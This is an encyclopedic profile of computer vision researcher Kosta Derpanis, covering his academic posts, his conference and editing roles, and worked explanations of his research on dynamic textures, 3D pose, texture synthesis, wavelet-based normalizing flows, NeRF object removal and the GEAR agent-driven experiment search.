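# Konstantinos Derpanis: career and research in computer vision

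## Who is Kosta Derpanis, and what posts has he held?

Konstantinos G. Derpanis, who goes by Kosta, is a computer vision researcher and an associate professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at York University in Toronto. He first studied motion in video, then moved on to 3D scenes and image generation, and now also does a good deal of work on what vision programs represent internally. He lists his main interests as computer vision, deep learning, generative AI and interpretability in *#KostasThoughts*, an online collection of his notes on research and academic life.

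Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images and video, such as how far away an object is or what a person in a clip is doing. Most current systems rely on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Given an image, the network computes layer after layer of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer such as "dog". Nobody chose these numbers and they come without labels, so an observer can learn very little from a correct answer about how the network reached it. Interpretability is the study of what neural networks represent internally and how they reach their outputs.

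### Degrees and first posts

Derpanis earned an honours BSc in computer science at the University of Toronto in 2000, then did both graduate degrees at York University. According to York's Lassonde School of Engineering, he finished his MSc in 2003 under John Tsotsos and Richard Wildes, and his PhD in 2010 under Wildes alone. His doctoral work, on recognising motion from the directions of patterns in video, received an honourable mention for the 2010 dissertation award of the Canadian Image Processing and Pattern Recognition Society.

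He also worked in Wildes's lab as a research associate, though York University's page for the lab gives no dates. They kept working together long after the degree. York University's *Publications*, the paper list of Derpanis's current lab, includes papers they co-authored in 2022 and 2024.

After York, he became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, working under Kostas Daniilidis in the GRASP Laboratory, the university's robotics lab. In 2012 he returned to Toronto for a faculty job at Ryerson University, now Toronto Metropolitan University.

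Derpanis almost certainly started at Ryerson University as an assistant professor, the usual entry rank. He is listed at that rank in the 2014–15 edition of Ryerson's *Faculty Credentials and Academic Qualifications*, part of the calendar that the university treats as its official record. NEXT Canada's biography *Kosta Derpanis*, which can be dated to about 2018 by the conference duties in it, lists him as an associate professor, so he was promoted between those two dates. York's 2021 announcement states that he joined Ryerson in 2012 "as an associate professor", but that would be unusual two years after a PhD, and the announcement probably gives his last rank there instead of his first.

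Ryerson's Faculty of Science gave Derpanis its Dean's Teaching Award in February 2016, according to Ryerson Computer Science's *Computer Science News & Announcements*. That October, one of his master's students, Adam Harley, won the Ryerson Gold Medal in the Faculty of Science. Harley, who had come to computer science from a psychology degree, built an interactive visualization that helps explain how convolutional neural networks, which are commonly used to analyse images, work.

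According to the NEXT Canada biography, Derpanis was also an adjunct professor at York, his old university, during these years, and an affiliate of Vision: Science to Applications, York's vision research programme.

### York and Samsung

He returned to York in the fall of 2021. That September, YFile (2021), the university's news service, introduced him as one of five new faculty members in the engineering school. He was the only one to join as an associate professor, and he has held that rank ever since.

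Alongside his York job, Derpanis has worked with the Samsung AI Centre Toronto, one of the electronics company's research labs, and some of his papers on 3D scenes came from that work. He described himself as a visiting professor at the centre on an older home page, where the last news item is from March 2022 and the call for students is for fall 2023. On the social network Bluesky, Derpanis (2025) called himself a computer vision scientist at Samsung. The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) listed his affiliation as "York University/Samsung AI Centre" for its 2026 meeting.

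His own 2026 biography does not mention Samsung. He may have left, but the omission is weak evidence of that, because short biographies and committee lists often leave out second affiliations. For example, the 2025 *Organizing Committee* list for the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) gives only his York affiliation, although he was still describing himself on Bluesky as a Samsung scientist that year. He held the Samsung role from about 2022 or earlier until at least late 2025, but it is unclear exactly when it began or whether it has ended.

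### The Vector Institute and the York lab

Derpanis is also a Faculty Affiliate of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. The title marks a university researcher's association with the institute rather than a job there. Vector gives its core research faculty a separate title, Faculty Member. Its profile of Derpanis lists his York professorship as his position.

In September 2018, Derpanis was in an early group of 63 affiliates that the Vector Institute selected from nine institutions across Ontario. The only other affiliate selected from Ryerson was Neil Bruce, who later wrote several papers with him. More than a hundred people now hold the title, according to the Vector Institute's *Newsroom*. Derpanis is also a member of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

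At York he founded the Computational Vision and Imaging Lab with Marcus Brubaker and Michael Brown, and the three became its directors. The lab launched its website in 2023. Brubaker works mainly on generative models, which produce new images or other data, and on determining the 3D shapes of proteins and viruses from electron microscope images. Like Derpanis, he held a visiting professorship at Samsung's Toronto centre. In August 2024 he went on leave from York to join Google DeepMind and stopped taking new students. Brown works on cameras and how they record light; one of his projects turned an off-the-shelf 360-degree camera into a light meter for whole rooms. Derpanis co-wrote most of the lab's interpretability papers.

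According to York University's *Join Us*, applicants to the lab apply to the department and name the professors they want to work with. A central committee makes admissions decisions in consultation with faculty. Applications usually open in October for a start the following September. The lab fully funds its graduate students, and having their own funding gives applicants no advantage. Master's students can enroll in either computer science or electrical and computer engineering, and both require a thesis. The lab generally doesn't take undergraduate interns from outside Canada.

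### Editing and conference work

Computer vision researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where volunteers review full papers roughly as they would for a journal. Derpanis has held several roles in this publishing system.

The longest-running of these roles is associate editor of the *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals. He already held the post when York hired him in 2021. An associate editor finds referees for individual submissions, reads their reports, and recommends whether the journal should publish.

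An area chair does something similar for a batch of conference papers, on a much tighter schedule. Derpanis was an area chair for four conferences in 2021: CVPR, the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), a robotics conference and a general AI conference. He was also an area chair for ECCV in 2022.

He has also regularly handled publicity for computer vision conferences. He was social media chair for CVPR 2022, ECCV 2022 and ICCV 2023. He was also one of two web chairs for ECCV 2022, and the organizers thanked both for working extra hours. The opening slides for CVPR 2024 list him among the organizers, apparently for publicity. He was publicity chair for CVPR in 2025, and again in 2026 with several others. At ECCV 2026 he shared publicity and social media with two colleagues. People in these roles announce deadlines, programme changes and results, but the roles give them no say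 in which papers are accepted.

Derpanis is due to be a program chair of CVPR in 2028. Program chairs run the conference's peer review. They recruit the area chairs, set the reviewing rules, oversee the assignment of papers and are responsible for the final decisions. Six people shared the job in 2025.

CVPR 2026 received 16,092 submissions, 24 percent more than the year before, and accepted 4,089 of them, or about one in four, according to Robotics & Automation News' *CVPR 2026 fields 16000 paper submissions on technical advances in AI* (2026). Submissions had more than doubled in five years, an average growth rate of at least about 15 percent a year. If they keep growing by 15 to 24 percent a year, the 2028 chairs will face roughly 21,000 to 25,000 papers. This extrapolation is crude, and a tighter limit on how many papers each author may submit would invalidate it. Even with no growth,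 the chairs would need to collect more than 48,000 reviews at three per paper.

### Teaching in public

Derpanis puts a fair amount of his teaching material online, where people outside York can use it. In late 2025, the pinned post on his Bluesky account was about the lecture slides for two of his courses. He also posts smaller teaching material there, such as a snapshot on 7 November 2025 of how research on diffusion models had evolved. These networks generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

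Derpanis's larger project, *#KostasVisualizations*, is a collection of 22 interactive visualizations, each built around one idea that students can "inspect, manipulate, and understand". Harley made something similar at Ryerson a decade earlier, but it showed the inside of a trained network, while most of these deal with the underlying mathematics. Seven cover projective geometry, which describes how a 3D world maps onto a flat image. Five cover signal processing, and the rest cover optimization, linear algebra, calculus and photography.

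Stereo vision gets three of the seven geometry pieces, and they build on each other. In the simplest setup, two identical cameras sit side by side and point the same way. A point in the scene then falls on the same row of pixels in both images, so a program looking for the match has to search one row and can ignore the rest of the picture. The sideways shift between the two positions gives the distance:

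Z = f × B / d

Here Z is the distance to the point, f the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B the distance between them and d the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, a shift of 50 pixels means the point is 2 metres away. A shift of 5 pixels means it is 20 metres away, and a one-pixel error then changes the answer by 3 metres or more. Real cameras are seldom aligned this neatly. Epipolar geometry, the subject of the second piece, describes which line to search when the cameras are at arbitrary positions and angles. Stereo rectification, the subject of the third, warps the two images so that those lines become matching rows and the simple formula applies again.

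The three optimization pieces are about how a neural network learns. Training usually works by gradient descent: measure how the error changes as each weight changes, then move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For one weight w the rule is

new w = w − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Derpanis calls one of the visualizations *The Goldilocks Principle of Learning Rates*, and a toy case shows why. Suppose the error is w²/2, so that the best weight is zero and the slope at any point is just w. Each step then multiplies w by (1 − η). With η at 0.01 the weight creeps towards zero by one percent a step. With η at 0.5 it halves every time. With η at 2.5 each step multiplies it by −1.5, so it leaps over the target and lands further away than it started, and it keeps doing so.

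Another of the three is about a common worry among students, that training will get stuck in a local minimum, a dip in the error that is not the lowest one. Derpanis says that local minima "are rarely the problem". The usual argument is that a network has millions of weights and a true local minimum has to curve upwards along all of them at once, so at most flat spots the error can still decrease in some direction.

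A few of the others are closely related to his own research. One example is steerable filters, which are small patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. The simplest kind needs only two filters, one for horizontal changes in brightness and one for vertical. Adding their responses, weighted by the cosine and sine of an angle, gives the exact response at that angle without building a new filter. His doctoral work depended on measuring orientation in much the same way, with time as an extra axis.

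## How did his doctoral research recognise motion in video?

A program can follow a car through a video by tracking the car's corners, but fire has no comparable features to track. A flame changes shape from one frame to the next, rough water keeps breaking up and re-forming, and a bush in the wind has thousands of leaves that all move slightly differently. People still recognise these patterns at once from their overall behaviour. Computer vision researchers call them dynamic textures. A program that recognises them could detect a forest fire, or ignore swaying branches in security footage.

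Optical flow, the usual tool for measuring motion, estimates where each point in one frame has moved in the next. It generally assumes that a point keeps its brightness as it moves and that neighbouring points move together, assumptions that fit flames or glittering water poorly. Around 2010 the most popular alternative was the linear dynamic system, a statistical model of how a clip looks and how it changes.

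Derpanis and Wildes (2010), in *Dynamic Texture Recognition Based on Distributions of Spacetime Oriented Structure*, instead measured the mix of motions in the clip as a whole, ignoring the individual elements. They extended the work in a journal paper, *Spacetime Texture Representation and Recognition Based on a Spatiotemporal Orientation Analysis* (2012), which is the source of the formulas below unless otherwise noted.

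### Motion as a slanted line

Stack the frames of a video like a deck of cards and they form a solid block, with two spatial axes, x and y, and a time axis, t. Now suppose a bright dot starts at x = 10 and moves right by two pixels per frame. It is at 12 in the next frame, then 14, then 16:

x = 10 + 2t

Inside the block, the dot traces a slanted line. If one frame is as thick as one pixel is wide, the line leans about 63 degrees away from the time axis. A dot moving one pixel per frame traces a line at 45 degrees to that axis, and a stationary dot traces one parallel to it. If the whole picture flickers, brightness changes over time but not across the image, so the pattern forms flat layers at right angles to the time axis.

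Speed and direction become an angle, called the spacetime orientation, which a program can measure much as it would measure the angle of an edge in a photograph. Smooth traffic has mostly one orientation, fire and water have many at once, and television static has all of them in roughly equal amounts. Derpanis and Wildes assume that two clips with a similar mix of orientations belong to the same category, and they acknowledge on the project page that this is a simplification.

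### From filters to a histogram

The program starts by measuring how much the brightness changes along a given direction θ in the block. It does this with a filter, a small block of positive and negative weights whose values come from the third derivative of a Gaussian (a bell-shaped blob) along θ. It slides the filter over the whole video, squares each response so that positive and negative ones don't cancel, and adds them up to get the energy in that direction:

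E(θ) = Σ (G₃(θ) ∗ I)²

Here I is the video, G₃(θ) is the filter, ∗ is convolution, which slides the filter across the video, and the sum runs over every point of the clip. The filters are steerable, so in three dimensions a filter for any direction can be made by combining ten fixed ones. Derpanis and a York colleague, J. M. Gryn, had published the three-dimensional version in 2005.

These energies still depend on what the moving thing looks like. Take vertical stripes and diagonal stripes that both slide right at two pixels per frame. The motion is identical, but the brightness changes along different directions in the two clips. What they share is that brightness stays constant along the line of motion, so all the change happens at right angles to that line, somewhere in a plane. The program therefore adds up the energy over four evenly spaced directions in the plane:

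Ẽ(n) = E(θ₀) + E(θ₁) + E(θ₂) + E(θ₃)

θᵢ = cos(πi/4) θₐ + sin(πi/4) θ_b, for i = 0, 1, 2, 3

The vector n points along the line of motion. For a velocity of (uₓ, u_y) pixels per frame, it is (uₓ, u_y, 1) scaled to length one, so the dot above has n = (2, 0, 1)/√5. θₐ and θ_b are two perpendicular directions in the plane. Four directions are enough because a third-derivative filter needs exactly four to cover a plane. The method doesn't work on a picket fence, for example, because its stripes run in only one direction. Several different motions would produce the same video, and the result still depends partly on the fence's appearance.

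The program repeats this for 27 orientations: one for no motion, 24 for eight directions at three speeds (half a pixel, one pixel and two pixels per frame), and two for flicker. High contrast inflates all of these energies, so the next step divides each by their total:

Ê(nᵢ) = Ẽ(nᵢ) / (Ẽ(n₁) + … + Ẽ(n₂₇) + ε)

Doubling the contrast quadruples every energy, above and below the line, and the ratio hardly changes. The small constant ε keeps noise in a nearly blank clip from looking like motion. It also supplies a 28th number:

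Ê(ε) = ε / (Ẽ(n₁) + … + Ẽ(n₂₇) + ε)

This number is close to one for a clear sky, where the others are near zero. The 28 numbers add up to one and form a histogram of the clip's motion, which shows how much rightward motion there is, for example, but not where in the picture it happens.

Recognition is then a matter of comparing histograms. Derpanis and Wildes tried several measures, and the one they mostly relied on was the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which their 2010 paper writes out as:

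s(x, y) = Σ √(xᵢ yᵢ)

Suppose there are only three bins, for no motion, rightward motion and flicker. An unknown clip has the histogram (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and a stored clip has (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Their similarity is √0.04 + √0.04 + √0.25 = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9. Identical histograms score 1 and histograms with no overlap score 0. Although 0.9 sounds high, a second stored clip with (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) would score about 0.99, and the unknown clip would take that clip's label. Derpanis and Wildes chose this simple nearest-neighbour rule so that good results could be credited to the histogram rather than to a sophisticated classifier.

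### Tests on fire, water and leaves

The standard test collection, from UCLA, had 50 scenes with four short greyscale clips of each. In the usual test, a program takes one clip and has to find another of the same scene among the remaining 199. Derpanis and Wildes's method scored 81 percent. It appeared to do worse than linear dynamic systems, which had reached 89.5 percent with the same matching rule and 97.5 percent with a stronger classifier.

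But all four clips of each scene came from the same camera position. In 2006, Woolfe and Fitzgibbon had averaged each clip into a single still image and matched the stills. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. A program could evidently do well by matching the appearance of a particular plant.

To fix this, they cut separate parts out of each clip and allowed matches only between different parts. With this rule, the accuracy of the linear dynamic systems fell from about 90 percent to 15 percent, or about 20 percent with better distance measures. Derpanis and Wildes split the clips into left and right halves and got 42.3 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier tests used small hand-picked windows and left out 11 awkward scenes. But Derpanis and Wildes also tried small windows, and separately tried leaving out the awkward scenes,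 and neither change made much difference, so their lead looks real.

Still, at 42.3 percent accuracy, most answers were wrong. The most common mistake was to match one windblown plant with another, which seems understandable. Derpanis and Wildes therefore regrouped the 50 scenes into seven categories (flames, fountains, smoke, turbulent water, waves, waterfalls and vegetation) and ran the test again. Accuracy rose to 92.3 percent. This somewhat overstates the performance, since 240 of the 400 half-clips show vegetation and a program that always answered "vegetation" would score 60 percent. Giving each category equal weight lowers the accuracy to about 87 percent, which is still good.

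Derpanis and Wildes had also drawn up the seven categories themselves. For the journal paper, they added a test with eight categories that other researchers had chosen, using clips from different viewpoints. Their method scored 73 percent on this test, against 52 to 70 percent for rival methods. The test had only 44 clips, so the lead over the best rival was about one clip. The program labelled all four clips of boiling water as plain "water".

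The journal paper also introduced a collection of 610 videos, sorted into five classes by the number of spacetime orientations each contained. The method classified them with 94 percent accuracy. The classes come from the same theory as the histogram, so this result is better evidence that the measurements work as intended than that the method beats others. Some of the errors were arguably faults in the labels. For example, the program matched a field of corn, planted in neat rows, with a wooden fence.

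### From textures to whole scenes

Derpanis also applied spacetime orientation to other problems. York University lists papers on dividing a video into regions (2009) and finding a particular action in longer footage (2010). He took the largest step, from textures to whole scenes, as a postdoctoral researcher, working with Matthieu Lecce, Daniilidis and Wildes.

A beach scene combines several textures, such as waves, sand and sky, and their arrangement matters. Derpanis, Lecce and colleagues therefore changed the method in *Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2012). They used filters of three sizes and divided the picture into a 4 × 4 grid, with a separate histogram for each cell. To compare two videos, the program adds up the similarities of matching cells. The researchers also restored the information about spatial appearance that the texture work had deliberately removed, because the way a street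 looks helps to identify it.

For testing they collected 420 colour clips in 14 categories, all from stationary cameras. The full method classified 74 percent correctly, or 79 percent with colour added. Accuracy was 63 percent for a version that used motion alone, 56 percent for GIST, a well-known summary of the edge directions in a still image, and 52 percent for the original texture method, which used one filter size and no grid. The main result was that combining appearance and motion was more accurate than using either alone. Accuracy ranged from 100 percent on ocean clips to only a third on snow clips.

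Moving cameras were a harder problem. On 130 internet videos with shaky footage and cuts, the method scored 41 percent, while a system that combined GIST and colour with measurements from chaos theory scored 52 percent. However, that system scored only 23 percent on the clips filmed with a stationary camera.

### Designed and learned filters

Derpanis and Wildes chose these filters mathematically rather than training them on data, so the method needs only a few labelled examples for comparison, and every number in the histogram has a known meaning. If the program confuses two clips, a researcher can look at the bins to see which motions the clips share. A neural network needs far more data because it learns its own filters, and its activations have no such known meaning.

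On scenes, learned networks had pulled ahead by the end of 2014. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (2014) introduced C3D, a network trained on 1.1 million sports videos. It scored 98.1 percent on the 420 stationary clips and 87.7 percent on the internet videos, compared with 80.7 and 43.1 for the 2012 method. (The 80.7 is higher than the original 74, probably because later tests used a stronger classifier.)

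This result is limited evidence about motion, because a network trained only on still photographs scored 96.7 and 87.7 percent in the same comparison, nearly as well as C3D. Much of the gain probably came from learning what things look like. Wildes and two other colleagues had also reached 96.2 percent on the stationary clips by combining designed filters with colour and a trained classifier.

Results for dynamic textures were more mixed. *Convolutional Neural Network on Three Orthogonal Planes for Dynamic Texture Classification* (2017) reports 99.5 percent accuracy on the 50 UCLA scenes, in a test that allowed identical viewpoints, but a designed method had already reached 100 percent. The learned networks showed clearer gains on larger collections. *Dynamic texture recognition using time-causal and time-recursive spatio-temporal receptive fields* (2017) ranks the best learned methods among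 the top performers but notes "a lack of understanding and interpretability".

Designed filters stayed competitive with learned ones longest where the categories depended on motion. In *A Spatiotemporal Oriented Energy Network for Dynamic Texture Recognition*, Hadji and Wildes (2017) stacked similar filters in layers, like a neural network but without training. Their network scored 95.6 percent on the 610-video collection, against 94 for the original method and 88 for C3D. C3D was at a disadvantage because the available texture collections were too small to retrain it on.

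A year later, they removed that handicap with a collection of more than 10,000 videos, described in *A New Large Scale Dynamic Texture Dataset with Application to ConvNet Understanding* (2018). The untrained filters still outscored networks trained on the new data by 86.8 percent to 84.0 on categories defined by motion, but the best network led by 80.0 to 79.0 on categories defined by appearance. Half of that network processed ordinary colour frames, and the other half processed the energies that Derpanis and Wildes had designed. On the motion categories, the half that used those energies scored 80.1 percent by itself, while an equivalent network that used optical flow scored 72.6.

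## What have he and his students built with deep learning?

At Ryerson, Derpanis moved from designing filters by hand to training networks that learn their own filters. In most of this work, the main idea is a better way to set up the problem for the network, such as dividing the space around a person into small cubes or splitting a photograph into coarse and fine detail.

### Human poses from one photograph

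A photograph doesn't record depth, so many different 3D poses can produce the same picture. For example, a bent arm might reach towards the camera or away from it. In most of the best programs around 2016, a network found the joints in the flat image, then a separate procedure fitted a plausible 3D skeleton to them. Derpanis had co-written one of these programs with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. Networks that went straight from the image to 3D coordinates had mostly done worse.

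*Coarse-to-Fine Volumetric Prediction for Single-Image 3D Human Pose* (2016) made the direct approach work by changing what the network predicts. Derpanis was third of the four authors, and the others (Georgios Pavlakos, Xiaowei Zhou and Daniilidis) were all at the University of Pennsylvania. Their program divides the space around the person into small cells called voxels. For each joint, the network scores how likely each voxel is to contain it, and the program picks the highest-scoring voxel.

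This helps most when the picture is ambiguous. For example, a hand might be equally likely to be 30 centimetres in front of the body or 30 centimetres behind it. A network trained to predict coordinates by minimising squared error does best by predicting the average, which puts the hand inside the body. A voxel grid can represent both positions as separate peaks. In a test with otherwise similar networks, switching from coordinates to voxels cut the average error per joint from 112 to 86 millimetres.

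The drawback is the grid's size, since 64 × 64 × 64 voxels for each of 16 joints come to more than 4 million scores. Pavlakos and colleagues therefore chained several networks, each predicting depth more finely than the last. Their best version had four stages, with 1, 2, 4 and 64 layers of depth, so the first stage only had to find the joints in the flat image. Its error was 65 millimetres, compared with 75 for a chain that used all 64 layers at every stage.

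On Human3.6M, a standard collection of videos with measured 3D poses, the full method had an average error of 71.9 millimetres. This is higher than the 65 millimetres because here the program had to estimate the person's distance from the camera. The best earlier method in the comparison had an error of 107.3, and the two-step method that Derpanis had co-developed had 113.0, even though it used video instead of single images. The full method's error was 59 millimetres for walking but 97 for sitting down, when the body hides some of its own joints.

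### Making new fire and water

In his doctoral work, Derpanis studied how to recognise dynamic textures, such as fire. He then worked on generating them with Mattie Tesfaldet and Brubaker, who were both at York. Their aim was to turn a short clip of a texture into a new clip that looks and moves like it without copying it. *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Dynamic Texture Synthesis* (Tesfaldet, Brubaker and Derpanis, 2017) uses one network for appearance and another for motion.

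The appearance network had learned to recognise objects in photographs. Earlier researchers had found that they could capture a still texture by measuring which of such a network's filters respond together:

Gᵢⱼ = average over all positions of (Aᵢ × Aⱼ)

Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the activations of filters i and j at the same position. If one filter responds to orange and another to vertical edges, their entry is large when the orange areas have vertical edges. The average doesn't show where in the picture this happens. The full table is called a Gram matrix.

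To model motion, Tesfaldet and colleagues built a network that follows the same steps as Derpanis's spacetime filters, but its weights were learned by training on optical flow. The learned filters resemble the hand-designed ones.

To make a new clip, the program starts with random noise and keeps both networks fixed. It adjusts the pixels to reduce

L = α × (appearance difference) + β × (motion difference)

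where each difference compares the Gram matrices of the new clip with those of the example, and α and β set the balance. A clip of 12 frames, just over a second of video, took one to three hours.

They showed 200 people pairs of clips, one real and one generated, and asked them to choose the more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, people would pick the real clip 50 percent of the time. They picked it 66.1 percent of the time after a 0.3-second look, and 79.6 percent after 1.2 seconds or more. A version that matched the optical flow directly did much worse, probably because flow describes textures such as flames poorly.

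Results varied widely by texture. Viewers picked the real clip about 54 percent of the time for one water clip and 56 percent for lava, which is close to guessing, but 92 percent for a candle flame and 99 percent for a flag. A flag's design has to be in the right place, and Gram matrices don't record position. The test also measured whether a clip looked real, not how closely it matched the original. Viewers couldn't reliably tell which clip of swirling cranberries was real, even though the program failed to reproduce the swirl.

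Separating appearance from motion also made it possible to combine the appearance of one source with the motion of another. The Ryerson Vision Lab's project page shows paintings of fire and water that move like real fire and water. The two sources have to be reasonably alike, though, because a flame's motion generally looks wrong on a picture of water.

The project became Tesfaldet's (2018) master's thesis at York, supervised by Brubaker and Derpanis. In the acknowledgements, Tesfaldet thanks Derpanis for five years of support and for introducing them to computer vision. Tesfaldet had earlier been a member of Derpanis's lab at Ryerson, and later went to McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, for a PhD under Derek Nowrouzezahrai and Christopher Pal.

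### Tracking points that disappear

Tesfaldet and Derpanis were still working together on motion in 2025. *Generative Point Tracking with Flow Matching* (Tesfaldet, Harley et al., 2025) is about following a chosen point through a video, including while something else hides it. Derpanis was the third of five authors, listed after Harley, his former master's student at Ryerson, and before Tesfaldet's two PhD supervisors.

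Most trackers give a single path, and they have the same problem with averages as the early pose networks. Suppose a ball rolls behind a pillar and could come out on either side. A tracker that minimises its average error may keep placing the ball behind the pillar even after it has almost certainly come out. Tesfaldet and colleagues built a generative tracker. Like existing trackers, it repeatedly refines an estimate by comparing image features, but it starts from random noise and gradually turns that into a plausible path. Different noise can produce a different path, so repeated runs can show the ball coming out on the left in some and on the right in others.

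Other groups have since extended this approach to forecasting. In *Generative Point Tracking and Forecasting*, Lu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to track points and predict where they will go. It outperformed earlier methods at forecasting.

### Building images from coarse to fine

The 2025 tracker learned by flow matching, a newer relative of a technique that Derpanis had worked on five years earlier. A normalizing flow is a reversible function that turns images into random noise. Run backwards, it turns fresh noise into new images. Because it is reversible, it also gives an exact probability density for any image x:

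p(x) = p_noise(f(x)) × |det J(x)|

Here f is the function, J is the matrix of its derivatives, and the determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Because the network has to be reversible, it can't discard anything. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has more than 3 million numbers, and the flow has to preserve all of them. Training a well-known flow called Glow on faces of only 256 × 256 pixels took an estimated 6,700 hours of GPU time.

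Yu, Derpanis and Brubaker (2020), in *Wavelet Flow*, made training much cheaper by splitting up the image first. They used the Haar wavelet, which replaces each block of four pixels with an average and three differences. Take a block with 10 and 12 in the top row and 20 and 22 in the bottom row. The average is 16. The columns differ from it by 1 and the rows by 5, and there is no diagonal difference. The top-left pixel is then 16 − 1 − 5 = 10, and the other three follow in the same way, so no information is lost. The averages form an image half as wide, and the program repeats the process until it reaches a single pixel. The probability of the whole image becomes

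p(I) = p(I₀) × p(D₀ | I₀) × p(D₁ | I₁) × … × p(Dₙ₋₁ | Iₙ₋₁)

where I₀ is the single pixel and Dᵢ holds the differences that turn image Iᵢ into one twice as wide. Each factor gets its own small flow. Generating an image means running them in order, but training does not, because the real photographs supply the coarse images that each flow needs. Researchers can therefore train all the flows separately and at the same time.

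Wavelet Flow took about 430 GPU hours to train on the 256-pixel faces, a fifteenth of the time Glow took, and a sixth of Glow's time on small pictures of bedrooms. The Glow figures are estimates from old training logs, but Yu and colleagues also timed both methods on their own hardware and found Wavelet Flow more than 30 times faster per image, so the speedup looks real. They were the first to train a normalizing flow on images of 1024 × 1024 pixels.

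The images were somewhat worse than Glow's. Some faces had eyes of different colours, or hair that was detailed on one side and smooth on the other. Yu and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. One possibility is that the flow for the finest details trained on small patches, which may never have contained both eyes. They also warned that easily made, convincing images at high resolution could make disinformation harder to fight.

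The paper lists Samsung among Derpanis's affiliations, so his connection with the company goes back to at least 2020, but he did this work as a Ryerson professor. The project began during Jason Yu's internship at Borealis AI, a Canadian research lab. Yu had already written a 2016 paper on optical flow with Harley and Derpanis. According to Yu's York University page, Yu defended a master's thesis in August 2020 and stayed for a doctorate under Brubaker and Derpanis.

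### Removing an object from a 3D scene

Derpanis worked at Samsung on editing 3D scenes. Suppose someone has photographed a garden from many angles and wants to remove a statue. Image-editing software can fill the hole in each photo, but the background it generates is slightly different each time, so the photos no longer show the same garden.

Mirzaei, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *SPIn-NeRF*, tackled this at the Samsung AI Centre Toronto, with Derpanis third of seven authors and Brubaker fifth. Ashkan Mirzaei and Tristan Aumentado-Armstrong were also at the University of Toronto, and neither appears to have been Derpanis's student. Their method builds on neural radiance fields, or NeRFs. A NeRF is a network that takes a position in space and a viewing direction and gives a colour and a density. To find the colour of a pixel, the program follows a ray out from the camera,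 divides it into sections and adds them up:

C = Σ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ

Section i has colour cᵢ, density σᵢ and length δᵢ, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of that section. If a ray crosses a haze that blocks 30 percent of the light and then hits a wall, the pixel's colour is 30 percent haze and 70 percent wall. Training adjusts the network until its pixels match the photographs.

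The user clicks a few points on and around the unwanted object in one photo. The program outlines the object, carries the outline to the other photos, and trains a NeRF to make the outlines agree in 3D. An existing image-editing network then fills the hole in each photo. The fills differ between photos, so a new NeRF trained to match them pixel by pixel would average them into a blur. Mirzaei and colleagues instead compared small patches by the activations they produce in a trained network, which allows similar textures to match even if their pixels don't line up. They also filled in the depth, because otherwise a false fog could form near the cameras.

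No good test existed, so they photographed ten scenes with and without an object. On a measure of visual difference where lower is better, their best version scored 0.453 and the best rival scored 0.488. A NeRF trained on the real photos without the object scored 0.408, so their method closed a bit less than half of the gap between the best rival and that NeRF. These scores relied on hand-drawn outlines, but automatic ones gave nearly the same results.

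The method assumes that the separate fills show the same things behind the object and differ only in texture. If the editing network put a door behind the statue in one photo and a hedge in another, comparing textures would not show which was right.

### AI agents that run experiments

Derpanis's 2026 work with Samsung colleagues includes a project outside vision. That March, Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a simple system that uses an AI agent to improve the training program of a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text. It keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. This method, called hill climbing, can get stuck because an edit that fails now might have worked after some other change.

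In *GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps a small population of programs instead of one. Derpanis was the fourth of five authors and listed affiliations with both Samsung and York. Ahmadreza Jeddi and Minh Ngoc Le, the first two authors, contributed equally. They and the last author, Babak Taati, were at the University of Toronto, and Hakki Karaimer was at Samsung.

The population has places for the program with the best score, for one that uses little memory, and for one that takes a different approach. At each step the agent either changes one program (mutation) or moves an idea from one program into another (crossover). In two of the three versions, separate code chooses the parent by a score that begins with

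g + β √(log(N + 2) / (n + 1))

where g is the average improvement that the program's offspring have made over it, n is how often it has been a parent, N is the total for the whole population and β is a fixed weight. The square root favours neglected programs: one that has never been a parent gets three times the bonus of one that has been a parent eight times. Further terms reward programs that differ from the rest of the population or from recent parents.

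Jeddi and colleagues compared three versions of GEAR with AutoResearch over 100 experiments each. GEAR-Prompt describes the rules to the agent in words, GEAR-Fixed puts them into code, and GEAR-Evolve also lets the agent rewrite that code. The score is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

| Method | Final score | Experiment at which it passed AutoResearch's final score | Peak memory (GB) |
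|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearch | 0.98232 | – | 60.2 |
| GEAR-Prompt | 0.98001 | 72 | 63.6 |
| GEAR-Fixed | 0.97914 | 84 | 66.2 |
| GEAR-Evolve | 0.97658 | 40 | 33.5 |

GEAR-Evolve's final score is only 0.6 percent lower than AutoResearch's, but AutoResearch improved by just 1.6 percent over its run. AutoResearch made 97 percent of that improvement in the first 25 experiments and none after the fiftieth, while every version of GEAR was still improving in the last 25.

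A change that fails at first can help later in the search. In its second experiment, GEAR-Evolve's agent increased the language model from 8 layers to 9, and the score got worse. The program stayed in the population anyway. Later experiments found that a smaller batch size, meaning less text per training step, gave better results and freed memory. At experiment 37 the agent tried 9 layers again with the smaller batches, and this time it worked. The agent then moved to 10 layers, and by experiment 40 it had passed AutoResearch's final score. AutoResearch also succeeded when it returned to 9 layers, but both of its attempts at 10 failed.

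The agent changed GEAR-Evolve's search code six times, always to fix pointless crossovers. For example, the code kept pairing a program with its own offspring, which already contained most of the parent's ideas, so the agent wrote a routine to trace each program's ancestry.

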